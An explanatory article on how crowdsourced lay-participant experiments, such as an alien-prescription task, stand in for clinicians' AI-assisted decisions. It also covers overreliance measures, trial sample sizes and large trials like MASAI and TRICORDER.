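# Crowdsourced experiments as stand-ins for medical decisions made with AI

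## What is a crowdsourced proxy experiment?

Doctors now make some decisions with advice from an AI system. For example, software may mark an area of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, as suspicious before a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Researchers want to know how this advice affects the radiologist's judgement, particularly when the advice is wrong. Many of them study this question in experiments without radiologists or mammograms. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own set of rules, called a "treatment plan", which the participant used to choose a single medicine. Depending on the condition, a red box showed an AI's recommendation and a short explanation before the participant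 decided, after a first decision, or not at all. The researchers were interested in people who have to be both quick and right, such as doctors in emergency rooms.

The emergency doctor's and the radiologist's decisions are target decisions, the real decisions that a study is meant to inform. The alien prescription study is a proxy experiment, a study whose participants, task or stakes stand in for those of another decision that is harder to study. A proxy experiment is crowdsourced when its participants are crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks on an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most crowd workers are also lay participants, meaning that they have no professional training in the field of the target decision, but some do have training, such as a nurse with a Prolific account. Lay participants can also be recruited elsewhere, for example when students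 who know no medicine take part in a university laboratory study.

### What the proxy replaces

A proxy can differ from the target decision in five respects: the people, the task, the stakes, the setting, and the outcome researchers measure. The alien experiment differs in all five.

A proxy experiment changes the task as well as the people, and the change of task probably matters as much. In the alien experiment, the right medicine follows from rules on the screen, so a participant who takes the time can check the AI's advice completely. A clinician reading a mammogram has no set of rules that settles the answer. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, makes a related distinction between tasks whose correct answer rests on human judgement, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a horse, and tasks whose answer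 lies in a biological or social process outside anyone's control, such as finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan. It also points out that people may rely on an AI more when they find the task hard, so a result from a hard task may not hold where the human is better than the machine.

The stakes are low, because giving a fictional alien the wrong pill harms no real patient. This is not unique to crowdsourced studies. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) found only one study whose task was risky in the experiment itself. Its participants took apart electric vehicle batteries for recycling.

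Substitutes for the setting and outcome are easier to overlook because even a study with real doctors can use them. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI tools for clinicians, argues that many designs, including those that offer a second opinion, tend to fall short of their aims outside the laboratory. It also objects to narrow measures of success, which miss other kinds of value that AI can bring to clinicians. Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy, response time and how often participants followed wrong advice. A hospital would care about those measures, but it would also want to know what happened to the patients.

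Studies can be proxies to different degrees. In a vignette study, for example, clinicians decide written or pictured cases outside the care of real patients, which keeps the people and much of the task but loses the stakes and the setting. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the five a study has changed, and whether its finding depends on any of them, than to ask whether it is a proxy. This concern is generally called external validity, which is how far a finding holds for people, tasks, settings and outcomes other than those of the study.

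### Doshi-Velez and Kim's division

Researchers often describe such studies using terms from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper divides tests of whether an AI system's explanations are good into three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation takes place within a real application, with the experts who work there, such as doctors performing diagnoses. An experiment still counts as application-grounded if the experts do a simpler or partial version of their task to save time and attract more volunteers.

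Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler experiments that "maintain the essence of the target application". The participants can be lay people, so researchers can recruit from a bigger pool and don't have to pay highly trained experts.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property of the model, such as how few features it uses, to stand in for the quality of its explanations, and then tries to improve that property. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mostly for types of model that experiments with people have already validated.

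Crowd studies with simplified cases are human-grounded, and the alien experiment, which Doshi-Velez co-authored, is a very clear example. But the division leaves out some of what a reader of medical studies needs, because it deals with explanations and sorts studies mainly by who takes part and how simple the task is. Going by Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a study in which a radiologist reads stored scans in a quiet office would count as application-grounded, even though no patient depends on her answers.

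The hardest part of the definition to justify is that a simple task keeps the "essence" of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) offer a tentative argument that applications that look very different may share the features that matter. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive language on social media both require a quick decision about one specific case. If time pressure determines which explanations help, an experiment on the second task could inform the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim present this as a hypothesis and describe how it might be tested. The test would start with a large table that has real tasks in the rows, explanation methods in the columns, and a measure of how well each method performed on each task in the cells. Statistical techniques could then identify the hidden factors that make tasks behave alike, and cheap experiments on simplified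 tasks could check whether those factors are the right ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that each cell requires an evaluation in the real application, which is expensive. The cheap experiments therefore depend on expensive ones for their justification. Until researchers have filled in enough of the medical rows, the claim that prescribing for an alien keeps the essence of an emergency room decision is a guess, though it may be a good one. Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of factors that might make tasks differ also includes the user's expertise, which a study loses when it recruits lay people instead of doctors.

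Later authors have applied these labels more broadly, so the label alone does not show whether any doctors took part. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) count one of their own online studies as application-grounded because the system's intended users were members of the public, which seems fair. It is harder to agree with Johnson (2025), who writes in *Raising the Stakes* of "application-grounded task design" in a study where Prolific participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. The task resembles diagnosis more closely than many puzzles do, but the study is human-grounded by the 2017 definitions.

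### Two meanings of "proxy task"

The phrase "proxy task" causes more trouble. Johnson uses it for tasks that are easy to learn and to run at scale, and that stand in for more complex decisions. In this sense prescribing for aliens is a proxy task because an easier domain has replaced medicine. Buçinca and colleagues mean something else: a task in which participants say what the AI will decide, instead of deciding the case themselves. (Doshi-Velez and Kim, to complete the muddle, put "proxy tasks" in their heading for evaluation without any humans.)

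"Prediction task" is a better name for what Buçinca and colleagues mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it forward simulation and list it among the standard human-grounded experiments. The alien study would become a prediction task if the participant saw the symptoms and the AI's explanation and had to predict which medicine the AI would recommend.

The change alters what counts as a good answer. Suppose the AI is about to recommend the wrong medicine for the alien. In the decision task, the participant does well by rejecting the recommendation, whereas in the prediction task she does well by predicting it. A prediction task can therefore measure how well people understand an AI, but not whether they follow bad advice, because they never make the decision themselves. In experiments about the fat content of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that results from a prediction task did not predict results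 from the corresponding decision task.

The two meanings are independent. Radiologists could do a prediction task on real mammograms, which would keep the medical setting but not have them make their own decisions. Participants in the alien experiment did make their own decisions, but outside medicine. An objection to one design does not automatically apply to the other, so a critic who writes only that "proxy tasks mislead" has not identified which design is at fault.

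### Overreliance and underreliance

Most studies in this field test whether people rely on an AI when they should. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, such as when a radiologist calls a patient back because the software marked a harmless shadow as a tumour. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, such as when the radiologist dismisses a real tumour that the software marked.

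Researchers turn these definitions into numbers in different ways. Johnson measures overreliance as the participant's error rate on cases the AI got wrong, and underreliance as the participant's error rate on cases the AI got right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, give a different formula for overreliance. They count only the cases in which a participant gave up a correct first answer because of the AI's advice, and divide by all the cases in which the participant and the AI disagreed at first.

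The two formulas can give very different results. Johnson's participants judged 40 images, each either healthy or diseased, and the AI was right on 28 and wrong on 12. Working alone, a participant might get 21 of the 28 right and 8 of the 12. After seeing the AI's advice, she abandons 2 of those 8 correct answers and stays wrong on the other 4 images, where she had made the same mistake as the AI. Johnson's formula gives an overreliance of 6 out of 12, or 50%. The other formula divides the 2 abandoned answers by the 15 images on which only she (8) or only the AI (7) was right before she saw the advice, which gives about 13%.

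Both figures are valid. They differ in whether the 4 images she would have got wrong anyway count as errors caused by the AI. To separate those cases from the rest, a researcher needs to know what the participant thought without the advice. One way to find out is to use a human-first design, in which participants commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In an AI-first design, participants see the advice before making their own judgement, so the researcher can't tell the two kinds of error apart.

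### How common lay samples are

Lai and colleagues searched the proceedings of major conferences on human-computer interaction and language technology from 2018 to 2021 and found decision tasks ranging from loan approval to speed dating. Medicine is well represented, with studies on reading chest X-rays, diagnosing balance disorders and assessing stroke patients in rehabilitation. Lai and colleagues class alien prescriptions as an "artificial" task, along with guessing the number of jellybeans in a picture. Researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available, which is why so many studies had participants predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Lai and colleagues give no figures on who took part, but they judge that experts are "seldom the subjects of study", even though many of the tasks call for expertise. They consider it unclear whether results from crowd workers would generalise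 to judges or doctors.

Raees and Papangelis found that participants were lay users or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The studies averaged about 309 participants, and around half acknowledged the limits of testing lay people on tasks outside their expertise. In a companion review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on human-computer interaction has largely overlooked the need to replicate realistic decisions.

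The figure of 20 out of 22 depends partly on how Raees and Papangelis selected the 22. They searched Scopus, a general database of academic literature, and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for work from 2018 onwards, using terms such as "appropriate reliance" and "over-reliance". Of the 729 results, they kept only full, peer-reviewed papers in which people made decisions with AI and the researchers measured appropriate reliance objectively. They dropped studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. These rules favour computer science. A study in a radiology journal that reported how many cancers the readers found, but never mentioned reliance, would probably have been excluded. The count therefore covers only the literature that measures reliance by name and does not show the share of lay participants in all research on medical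 AI.

Doctors are almost absent from that literature, however. Raees and Papangelis list three studies with a medical task. One is on diagnosis, and it is the only one whose participants they class as users of the system rather than crowd workers. The other two, including the experiment with the aliens, are on drug prescription, and the review also lists both under logic puzzles.

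## Why are large randomised trials of medical AI hard to run?

A randomised controlled trial uses chance to decide which people, clinicians or clinics receive an intervention. If chance alone decides which patients a doctor assesses with an AI's help, the two groups of patients should be alike in every other way, so researchers can attribute a difference in their outcomes to the AI. A trial in working hospitals can also keep everything about the target decision that the alien experiment replaced. Researchers use proxies largely because such a trial needs many patients, several years, and the cooperation of busy people.

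### Rare outcomes

The outcomes that matter most to patients are often rare. In breast screening, for example, only one or two women in every thousand turn out to have a cancer that the screening missed. To find out whether an AI changes that number, researchers have to compare two very small proportions. The standard formula for the number of people they need in each group, or "arm", of the trial is:

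n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people who have the outcome without and with the AI, respectively. The two z values depend on how sure the researchers want to be. They are usually 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the trial's "power"). The square of their sum is about 7.85.

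Suppose an AI reduces missed cancers from 2.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 women, which would be a large effect for a piece of software. The square bracket is then 0.003494, and the squared difference in the denominator is 0.00000025. Their ratio is nearly 14,000, and multiplying it by 7.85 gives about 110,000 women per arm, or 220,000 in all. Fewer than 400 of them would have a missed cancer, and the result would depend almost entirely on how those cases were split between the arms.

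An experiment that measures accuracy needs a far smaller sample. If AI advice raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 76%, the same formula gives about 860 decisions per arm. The relative improvement is much smaller than in the cancer example (about 9% against 25%), but every decision adds information because it is either right or wrong.

The formula assumes that the 860 decisions are independent, but each participant makes several, and a careful participant will tend to get most of them right. The correlation ρ measures this similarity, and is 0 when one person's decisions are no more alike than decisions made by different people. To account for it, statisticians multiply the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person. With 12 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.05, or 1.55. This raises the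 860 decisions to about 1,330, so each arm needs about 110 participants. The experiment would need about 220 people in total, fewer than the average study in Raees and Papangelis's review had.

Halving the difference between the arms quadruples the sample a trial needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. This matters in hospitals, where a tool may have only half its effect if half the doctors ignore it.

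### Clinicians' time

Recruiting 220 radiologists is much harder than recruiting 220 lay people online, and asking fewer radiologists to read more cases only partly makes up for the smaller number. If each participant in the accuracy experiment made 100 decisions instead of 12, the experiment would still need about 51 people per arm and nearly four times as many decisions in total. With a correlation of 0.05, it would need at least about 43 people per arm however many cases each person read, because extra cases from the same radiologist mostly add information about that radiologist.

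One way round this is to have every clinician decide some cases with the AI and some without. Comparing each clinician's two sets of decisions largely cancels out differences in general skill. But clinicians remember what they have seen, which creates a new problem.

### Spillover and assignment by clinic

A radiologist who has watched the software mark faint specks of calcium may start to look for them in unmarked images. Her unaided readings would then improve, making the AI seem less helpful than it is. She could also get used to the marks and read less carefully without them, which would make the AI seem more helpful than it is. In either case, the comparison group no longer shows how doctors would work if they had never used the AI.

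*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, lists this kind of spillover among the threats to a trial's validity, along with unauthorised AI use in the comparison group. It advises researchers to choose the unit they randomise according to how the influence spreads. If colleagues in a clinic learn from each other, the whole clinic should be assigned either to use the AI or to work without it. Trials outside AI have long done this. The *EDUCORE project*, a trial of a visual method for teaching patients to control their blood pressure, randomised 22 health centres for the same reason.

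A trial that assigns whole clinics needs more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. They live in the same area, see the same doctors, and have their illnesses recorded in the same way. The design effect applies again, but m is now the number of patients per clinic, which can be very large.

A British trial called TRICORDER gives realistic values for practice size and the correlation between patients in the same practice. It tested a stethoscope that records the heart's sound and electrical signal for 15 seconds and sends them to algorithms that look for three kinds of heart disease. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), put the average general practice at 8,500 patients and took a correlation of 0.01 from earlier literature. If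 a trial followed every patient in such practices to detect the fall from 2.0 to 1.5 events per 1,000, the design effect would be 1 + 8,499 × 0.01, or about 86. Each arm would then need more than nine million people instead of 110,000. That is about 1,100 practices per arm, in a country with a little over 8,000 in total.

That figure is probably too pessimistic. For an event this rare, a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the rate's standard deviation between practices was more than twice the average rate. If the standard deviation were about a fifth of the average, the correlation would be nearer 0.0001, the design effect would be 1.85, and 24 practices per arm would be enough. Researchers have to choose a value for the correlation before they start, and their choice can determine whether the trial appears feasible.

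### Approval and hospital systems

Kelshiker and colleagues' protocol also shows the administrative work involved. The trial needed approval from a national research ethics authority and written consent from the leaders of every practice. The regulator had already authorised the stethoscope and its algorithms as medical devices, and the regional health bodies had to agree on guidelines for what a doctor should do after a positive result. The team then visited each practice that received the device, installed an app on every clinician's phone, and paired every phone with every stethoscope. Practices with poor WiFi could not take part.

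Ethics also limits what a trial can test. Researchers who study overreliance want to see what people do when the AI's advice is wrong. In a proxy experiment they can choose how often that happens, but an ethics committee is unlikely to let them deliberately give false advice about real patients. In a clinical trial, even with a bigger budget, they have to wait for the AI to make its own mistakes, which may be infrequent and may be discovered only months later.

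Clinicians may not use a tool even after it is approved and installed. The TRICORDER trial (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, same title as the protocol) randomised 205 practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. The practices with the AI stethoscope had about 702,000 of those patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with it. After 12 months, 70% of these practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Kelshiker explained in NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that the device added steps to routine care and did not fit well with the electronic record systems.

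The two arms did not differ in how often doctors diagnosed heart failure. The rate in the arm given the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the other arm, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.86 to 1.02. Patients whom doctors examined with the device received more diagnoses, but doctors chose whom to examine, and presumably chose people with symptoms, so this comparison was not randomised. The trial shows fairly clearly what happens when a health service hands out these stethoscopes with this amount of support, but it provides much less evidence about how doctors weigh the AI's result.

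### Long follow-up and replaced models

Some outcomes also take years to appear. Researchers can count the cancers that radiologists find as soon as the biopsy results arrive, but they have to wait to learn which cancers the radiologists missed. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the registration of a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, allowed 15 months to measure how many cancers the screening detected and 43 months to measure how many it missed. The main outcome of the randomised trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* requires 27 months of follow-up, so the researchers planned from the start to publish other results first.

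Developers do not wait for a trial to finish before updating their software. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the commercial system Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1% for the older one, but the two did about equally well on cancers that screening had missed (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that buys the new version can therefore draw some reassurance from the trial of the old one, but it has to assume that radiologists respond to both in the same way, which a comparison on stored images can't test.

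If researchers update the AI during a trial, they can no longer tell which version produced the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version in advance. This makes the comparison cleaner, but by the time a long trial ends, the version it tested will be out of date.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial overcame most of these obstacles. It randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Lancet, 2026). In the comparison arm, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other arm, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also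 marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Their rate is also a better test of the AI than the number of cancers detected, since some of the extra cancers that a sensitive system finds might never have caused harm.

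The researchers designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less good than the old one, rather than trying to show that AI prevented interval cancers. This made sense because the AI was meant to save work, and a health service might accept a similar result from fewer readings. They set the margin at 20%, so the trial would succeed if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times as high as with standard reading.

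The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without. The ratio was 0.88, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the margin of 1.2. Sensitivity, the proportion of women with cancer whom the screening identified, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the proportion of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms. In an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

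These are good results, but the main one is based on few events. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the other, so the published rates imply roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. With so few cancers, an observed ratio of 1.00 would have had a confidence interval extending to about 1.35, well past the margin. MASAI therefore succeeded partly because the AI arm did somewhat better, and a trial of this size could easily have failed to show that two equally good methods were equally good. The trial also can't show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the observed rates were the true ones, a trial would need about 590,000 women per arm, by the formula above, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

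### What made it feasible in Sweden

Sweden already invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, so Lång and colleagues could add the trial to the invitation letters instead of searching for participants. The trial had no exclusion criteria and the ethics authority waived written consent, so every eligible woman who came for screening took part unless she opted out.

Randomisation took almost no effort. After a woman had her mammogram, the hospital's image archive automatically assigned it to one of the two arms and put it on the right list for the radiologists. Four screening sites sent their images to a single reading unit in Malmö, so the researchers had to adapt only one workflow. To find out who had cancer, they linked the trial to the regional cancer registry and checked the records of women called back for tests. Most of the women would have returned for the next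 screening round anyway.

The trial also avoided the usual shortage of clinicians, because the readings were part of the radiologists' normal work. Only 16 radiologists took part, and the AI reduced their workload. A laboratory study, by contrast, requires extra time from radiologists on top of their clinics.

Spillover could still occur in MASAI because the same 16 radiologists read for both arms, each rolling a die before a session to decide which arm to read. If they applied what they learned from the AI to mammograms read without it, the two arms would have become more alike. This similarity makes it harder to show that a new method is better, but can make it easier to show that it is no worse.

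The trial is of limited use for studying overreliance. It mixed AI-first and human-first reading, because the radiologists saw the AI's risk score before they began but looked at each image first without the AI's marks and then with them. They also had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the AI was obviously wrong. The trial's registered outcomes include cancers, recalls, workload and cost, but not how often a radiologist gave up a correct judgement because of the AI. The trial tested a whole way of organising screening and was not designed to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having one reader or two.

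### What most trials look like

Few trials of medical AI resemble MASAI. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found 31 randomised trials of AI in the treatment of heart and circulatory disease, published between 2017 and 2026. Together they included almost 1.7 million patients, 92% of them in TRICORDER. The median trial had 455 patients and followed them for six months. Eighteen of the 31 took place at more than one centre.

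Twenty-two of the trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but in most cases this outcome was a step in the process of care, not a change in the patient's health. One German trial with 120 patients measured how long it took to assess a heart scan, and found that AI cut the time by 27%. That may be useful to a hospital, but faster readings aren't necessarily better. Ong and colleagues pooled the trials that measured health and tested AI systems that support decisions based on images. Patients in the AI groups had about a quarter fewer major events such as heart attacks. However, Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence across all their outcomes as low or very low, and judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias.

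Reviews of other fields of medicine have found similar results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 randomised trials from 17 countries, with samples ranging from 20 people to 288,832 clinical interactions. Only four of these trials randomly assigned whole groups, such as clinics. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises an earlier count of 39 trials, of which 59% took place at a single centre and about 18% had fewer participants than they needed. For another fifth, the researchers did not report a power calculation. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that AI systems clearly change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. It calls for trials large enough to measure effects on deaths.

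Many of these trials therefore kept real doctors and patients but replaced the outcome with one quicker to measure. Even MASAI did this to some extent, since it used interval cancers in place of deaths from breast cancer, which are rarer and come later.

### Can trials be made cheaper?

MASAI and TRICORDER are also the best evidence against giving up on large trials. Both used existing systems. TRICORDER's researchers had no direct contact with patients and took their results from a database that pools general practice and hospital records in north-west London. Each additional patient adds little to the cost of such a trial, so needing 220,000 people is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

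Kelshiker and colleagues acknowledge that the codes doctors enter in routine records are less detailed than forms designed for research. If a doctor never records a diagnosis, the trial can't count it. Trials that use routine records also still need approvals. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records*, which draws on its authors' experience of running such trials, lists ethics, research governance and recruiting primary care practices among the main practical issues. And a trial can use a screening programme or shared database only if the country already has one.

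In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose reusing trial data when a model is replaced. They consider AI systems that pick out high-risk patients for an extra test or treatment. Researchers can run the new version on the data of patients from the old version's trial. If both versions flag the same patient, she would have received the same care under either, so her result can be reused in the new trial. That trial then mainly needs to recruit patients whom only the new version flags.

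Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial in which an AI selects women for an additional MRI scan. They assumed that 2% of the selected women would have the cancer outcome without the scan, and that scanning would reduce that rate by 30%. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women, a fifth of whom would have the scan. On 130,712 real mammograms, an older model had flagged 46.6% of the women whom the newer model placed in its top 5% for risk. Reusing those women's data would cut recruitment by 9,503 and save about $2.85 million in scans. The saving depends heavily on how similar the models are. With a third model, trained to predict breast density instead of cancer, the overlap was only 2.5%.

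The method also requires the two trials to be comparable. The patients, the disease and the treatment must not have changed between them, and clinicians must follow the AI's recommendations in both. Assuming that clinicians will do so is reasonable when a flag leads more or less automatically to a scan. It is much less reasonable when the AI offers advice that a doctor can reject, because whether doctors follow the advice is then one of the main things the trial is meant to measure.

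## How is a study designed for participants with no medical training?

A researcher who can't test doctors has to turn the doctor's decision into one that people with no medical training can learn in a few minutes. This involves choosing a domain, teaching it, setting the AI's accuracy, assigning participants to conditions, collecting their decisions and scoring them. At each step the researcher controls something that a hospital trial doesn't, often by removing something that doctors face.

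### Choosing a domain

Lay participants need to be able to form an opinion without the AI. A participant who can only guess has no reason to reject the AI's advice, so her overreliance shows little about how trained people weigh advice against their own judgement. Researchers have tried to address this by using tasks based on everyday knowledge, setting tasks in an invented world, or teaching participants to read real medical images.

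Buçinca and colleagues relied on participants' everyday knowledge in their experiments on the fat content of meals. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. As in diagnosis, they had to judge ambiguous images from experience, with no rule on the screen to settle the answer. The drawback is that researchers can't control what participants have learned from experience, and in this case it wasn't much. Participants without AI got 46% of these yes-or-no questions right, which is no better than chance.

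A study can be set in an invented world, where all participants start with the same knowledge. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, chose alien patients so that participants' medical knowledge would not affect their answers. Johnson's diseased creatures made of blocks serve the same purpose. Like a doctor, a participant prescribing for an alien combines several symptoms to choose a treatment, but without the uncertainty of a real diagnosis.

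*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used 3,166 real chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia. Lay participants saw a page that pointed out the lungs and heart, answered a multiple-choice question about it, and then judged whether each X-ray was normal or showed pneumonia. An AI picked out two similar X-rays for comparison, one normal and one with pneumonia, but did not give its own answer.

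Liu and colleagues studied how an AI should choose these examples. When they trained it only to classify X-rays, its examples helped participants no more than random ones did (63.8% correct versus 65.9%). When they also trained it on lay people's judgements of which X-rays looked alike, participants got 79.1% right.

Participants could match each X-ray to whichever example it resembled more, without knowing what pneumonia looks like. The same method worked on photographs of butterflies and moths, where the better examples raised accuracy from 60.5% to 95.3%. The X-ray task is therefore less like medical practice than its real images suggest. A radiologist also has to consider other diseases and the patient's history, and usually doesn't have one labelled example of each possible answer beside the image. Other studies also give medical images to untrained people, asking them to judge photographs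 of skin for melanoma.

The choice of domain should depend on the research question. An invented world suits questions about effort, such as whether people in a hurry bother to check advice, because the researcher knows that checking would have worked. It is a poor choice for studying judgement under uncertainty because its rules remove the uncertainty.

### The alien prescription task

Narayanan and colleagues built the first version of the alien task, and Lage, Chen and colleagues extended it in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Both teams wanted to know what makes an AI's explanation easy to use. They wrote explanations by hand as "decision sets", or lists of if-then rules, to resemble the output of a machine learning system. Each question involved a different alien with its own rules, so participants could not reuse what they had learned about earlier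 aliens. An on-screen dictionary listed the drugs in each class.

Lage and colleagues gave some participants a task about the aliens' food instead of their medicine, with rules that had the same structure. The researchers designed the medical version to feel riskier, but similar kinds of complexity slowed people down in both. Adding new concepts to an explanation could add around 20 seconds to the response time, while making it longer added around 10. The medical wording therefore seems to have made little difference to how people worked through the rules. This is useful to researchers who want general findings about explanations, but it also suggests that adding drug names to a puzzle does little to make it resemble a medical decision.

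Lage and colleagues asked participants to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, or say whether changing a symptom would affect the recommendation. These tasks couldn't measure overreliance, for the same reason that prediction tasks can't. Swaroop and colleagues turned the puzzle into a decision task by asking participants to choose a medicine, with or without an AI's recommendation.

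One alien in the study was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. Five of the eight rules in its treatment plan led to medicines, and the other three led to "intermediate symptoms", which the participant had to infer before using them. Under one rule, brain fog or any of three other symptoms meant low blood pressure. Another rule was to give tranquillisers to an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. This alien had the first three symptoms, and the participant could infer the fourth from its brain fog, so tranquillisers were a correct answer.

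Vitamins were also an option, because brain fog also implied broken bones, and an alien with broken bones, thirst and vomiting could have vitamins. The best medicine was the one that used the most observed symptoms. Tranquillisers used four (migraine, thirst, bloating and brain fog) and vitamins used three (brain fog, thirst and vomiting), so tranquillisers scored 1 point and vitamins half a point. The other three medicines scored nothing because each required a symptom the alien did not have.

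The AI recommended tranquillisers for this alien and gave low blood pressure as the reason. A participant could check this reason quickly, but had to work through the remaining rules to find out whether another medicine was better. This is why Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines. If the AI recommended vitamins, a quick check would show that they were allowed, and a participant who stopped there would miss the better answer.

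The researchers also wrote easy and hard puzzles that looked alike, with a similar number of rules of similar length. The hard puzzles required more checking to find the best medicine. This kind of control would be difficult to achieve with real X-rays, because a hard X-ray may look different from an easy one in many ways at once.

### Teaching the task and screening participants

Before treating any aliens, Swaroop and colleagues' participants read instructions and had to get three practice questions right. Those who failed could try a second set, and the study ended for anyone who failed both. The researchers gave feedback only during practice. In the second of their two experiments, 75 of 403 recruits failed. The researchers also removed 12 people who had answered several questions in under three seconds or had taken far longer on one question than on the rest, which left 316 participants.

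Lage and colleagues used a similar practice test and lost many more people. They recruited 900 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 367. They acknowledge that excluding people who failed may have raised average accuracy, but say it helped remove many who were rushing to get paid. Liu and colleagues excluded 34 of the 296 recruits in their X-ray experiment for failing the question about the instructions, and another 10 for failing later attention checks.

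Screening makes lay participants more like doctors in one respect, since doctors have also had to pass tests in their field, but it can't give participants experience. After practicing on three aliens, a participant knows the rules but has little idea which cases are typical or what mistakes she tends to make. A doctor might use knowledge of both to decide when to doubt an AI.

### Setting the AI's accuracy

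The food and alien experiments had no working AI. The researchers prepared the recommendations themselves and presented them as an AI's output. Lai and colleagues list 11 papers that used this method, which researchers call "Wizard of Oz" after the man behind the curtain in the story.

Swaroop and colleagues gave their simulated AI a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine, a 20% chance of recommending the second-best, and a 20% chance of recommending a wrong one. Its average score was therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.70. They had the AI always recommend the best medicine the first two times, because earlier research had found that people who see an AI make early mistakes may distrust it from then on. They then adjusted the chances for later recommendations to keep the average at 0.70.

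Buçinca and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 75%. It made its mistakes at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant, though the meals shown at those questions varied. This kept a run of early errors from making one group more suspicious of the AI than another.

A high AI error rate also saves money. An AI that was right 95% of the time would make about one mistake in 24 questions instead of six mistakes. The researchers would have needed about five times as many questions or participants to collect as many observations of people facing wrong advice.

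However, the high error rate may change how people behave. Participants who see the AI fail on a quarter of the plates have good reason to check its advice. A radiologist may see a long run of correct results before a wrong one and could become less watchful, so a study with frequent errors might underestimate how much radiologists over-rely on AI.

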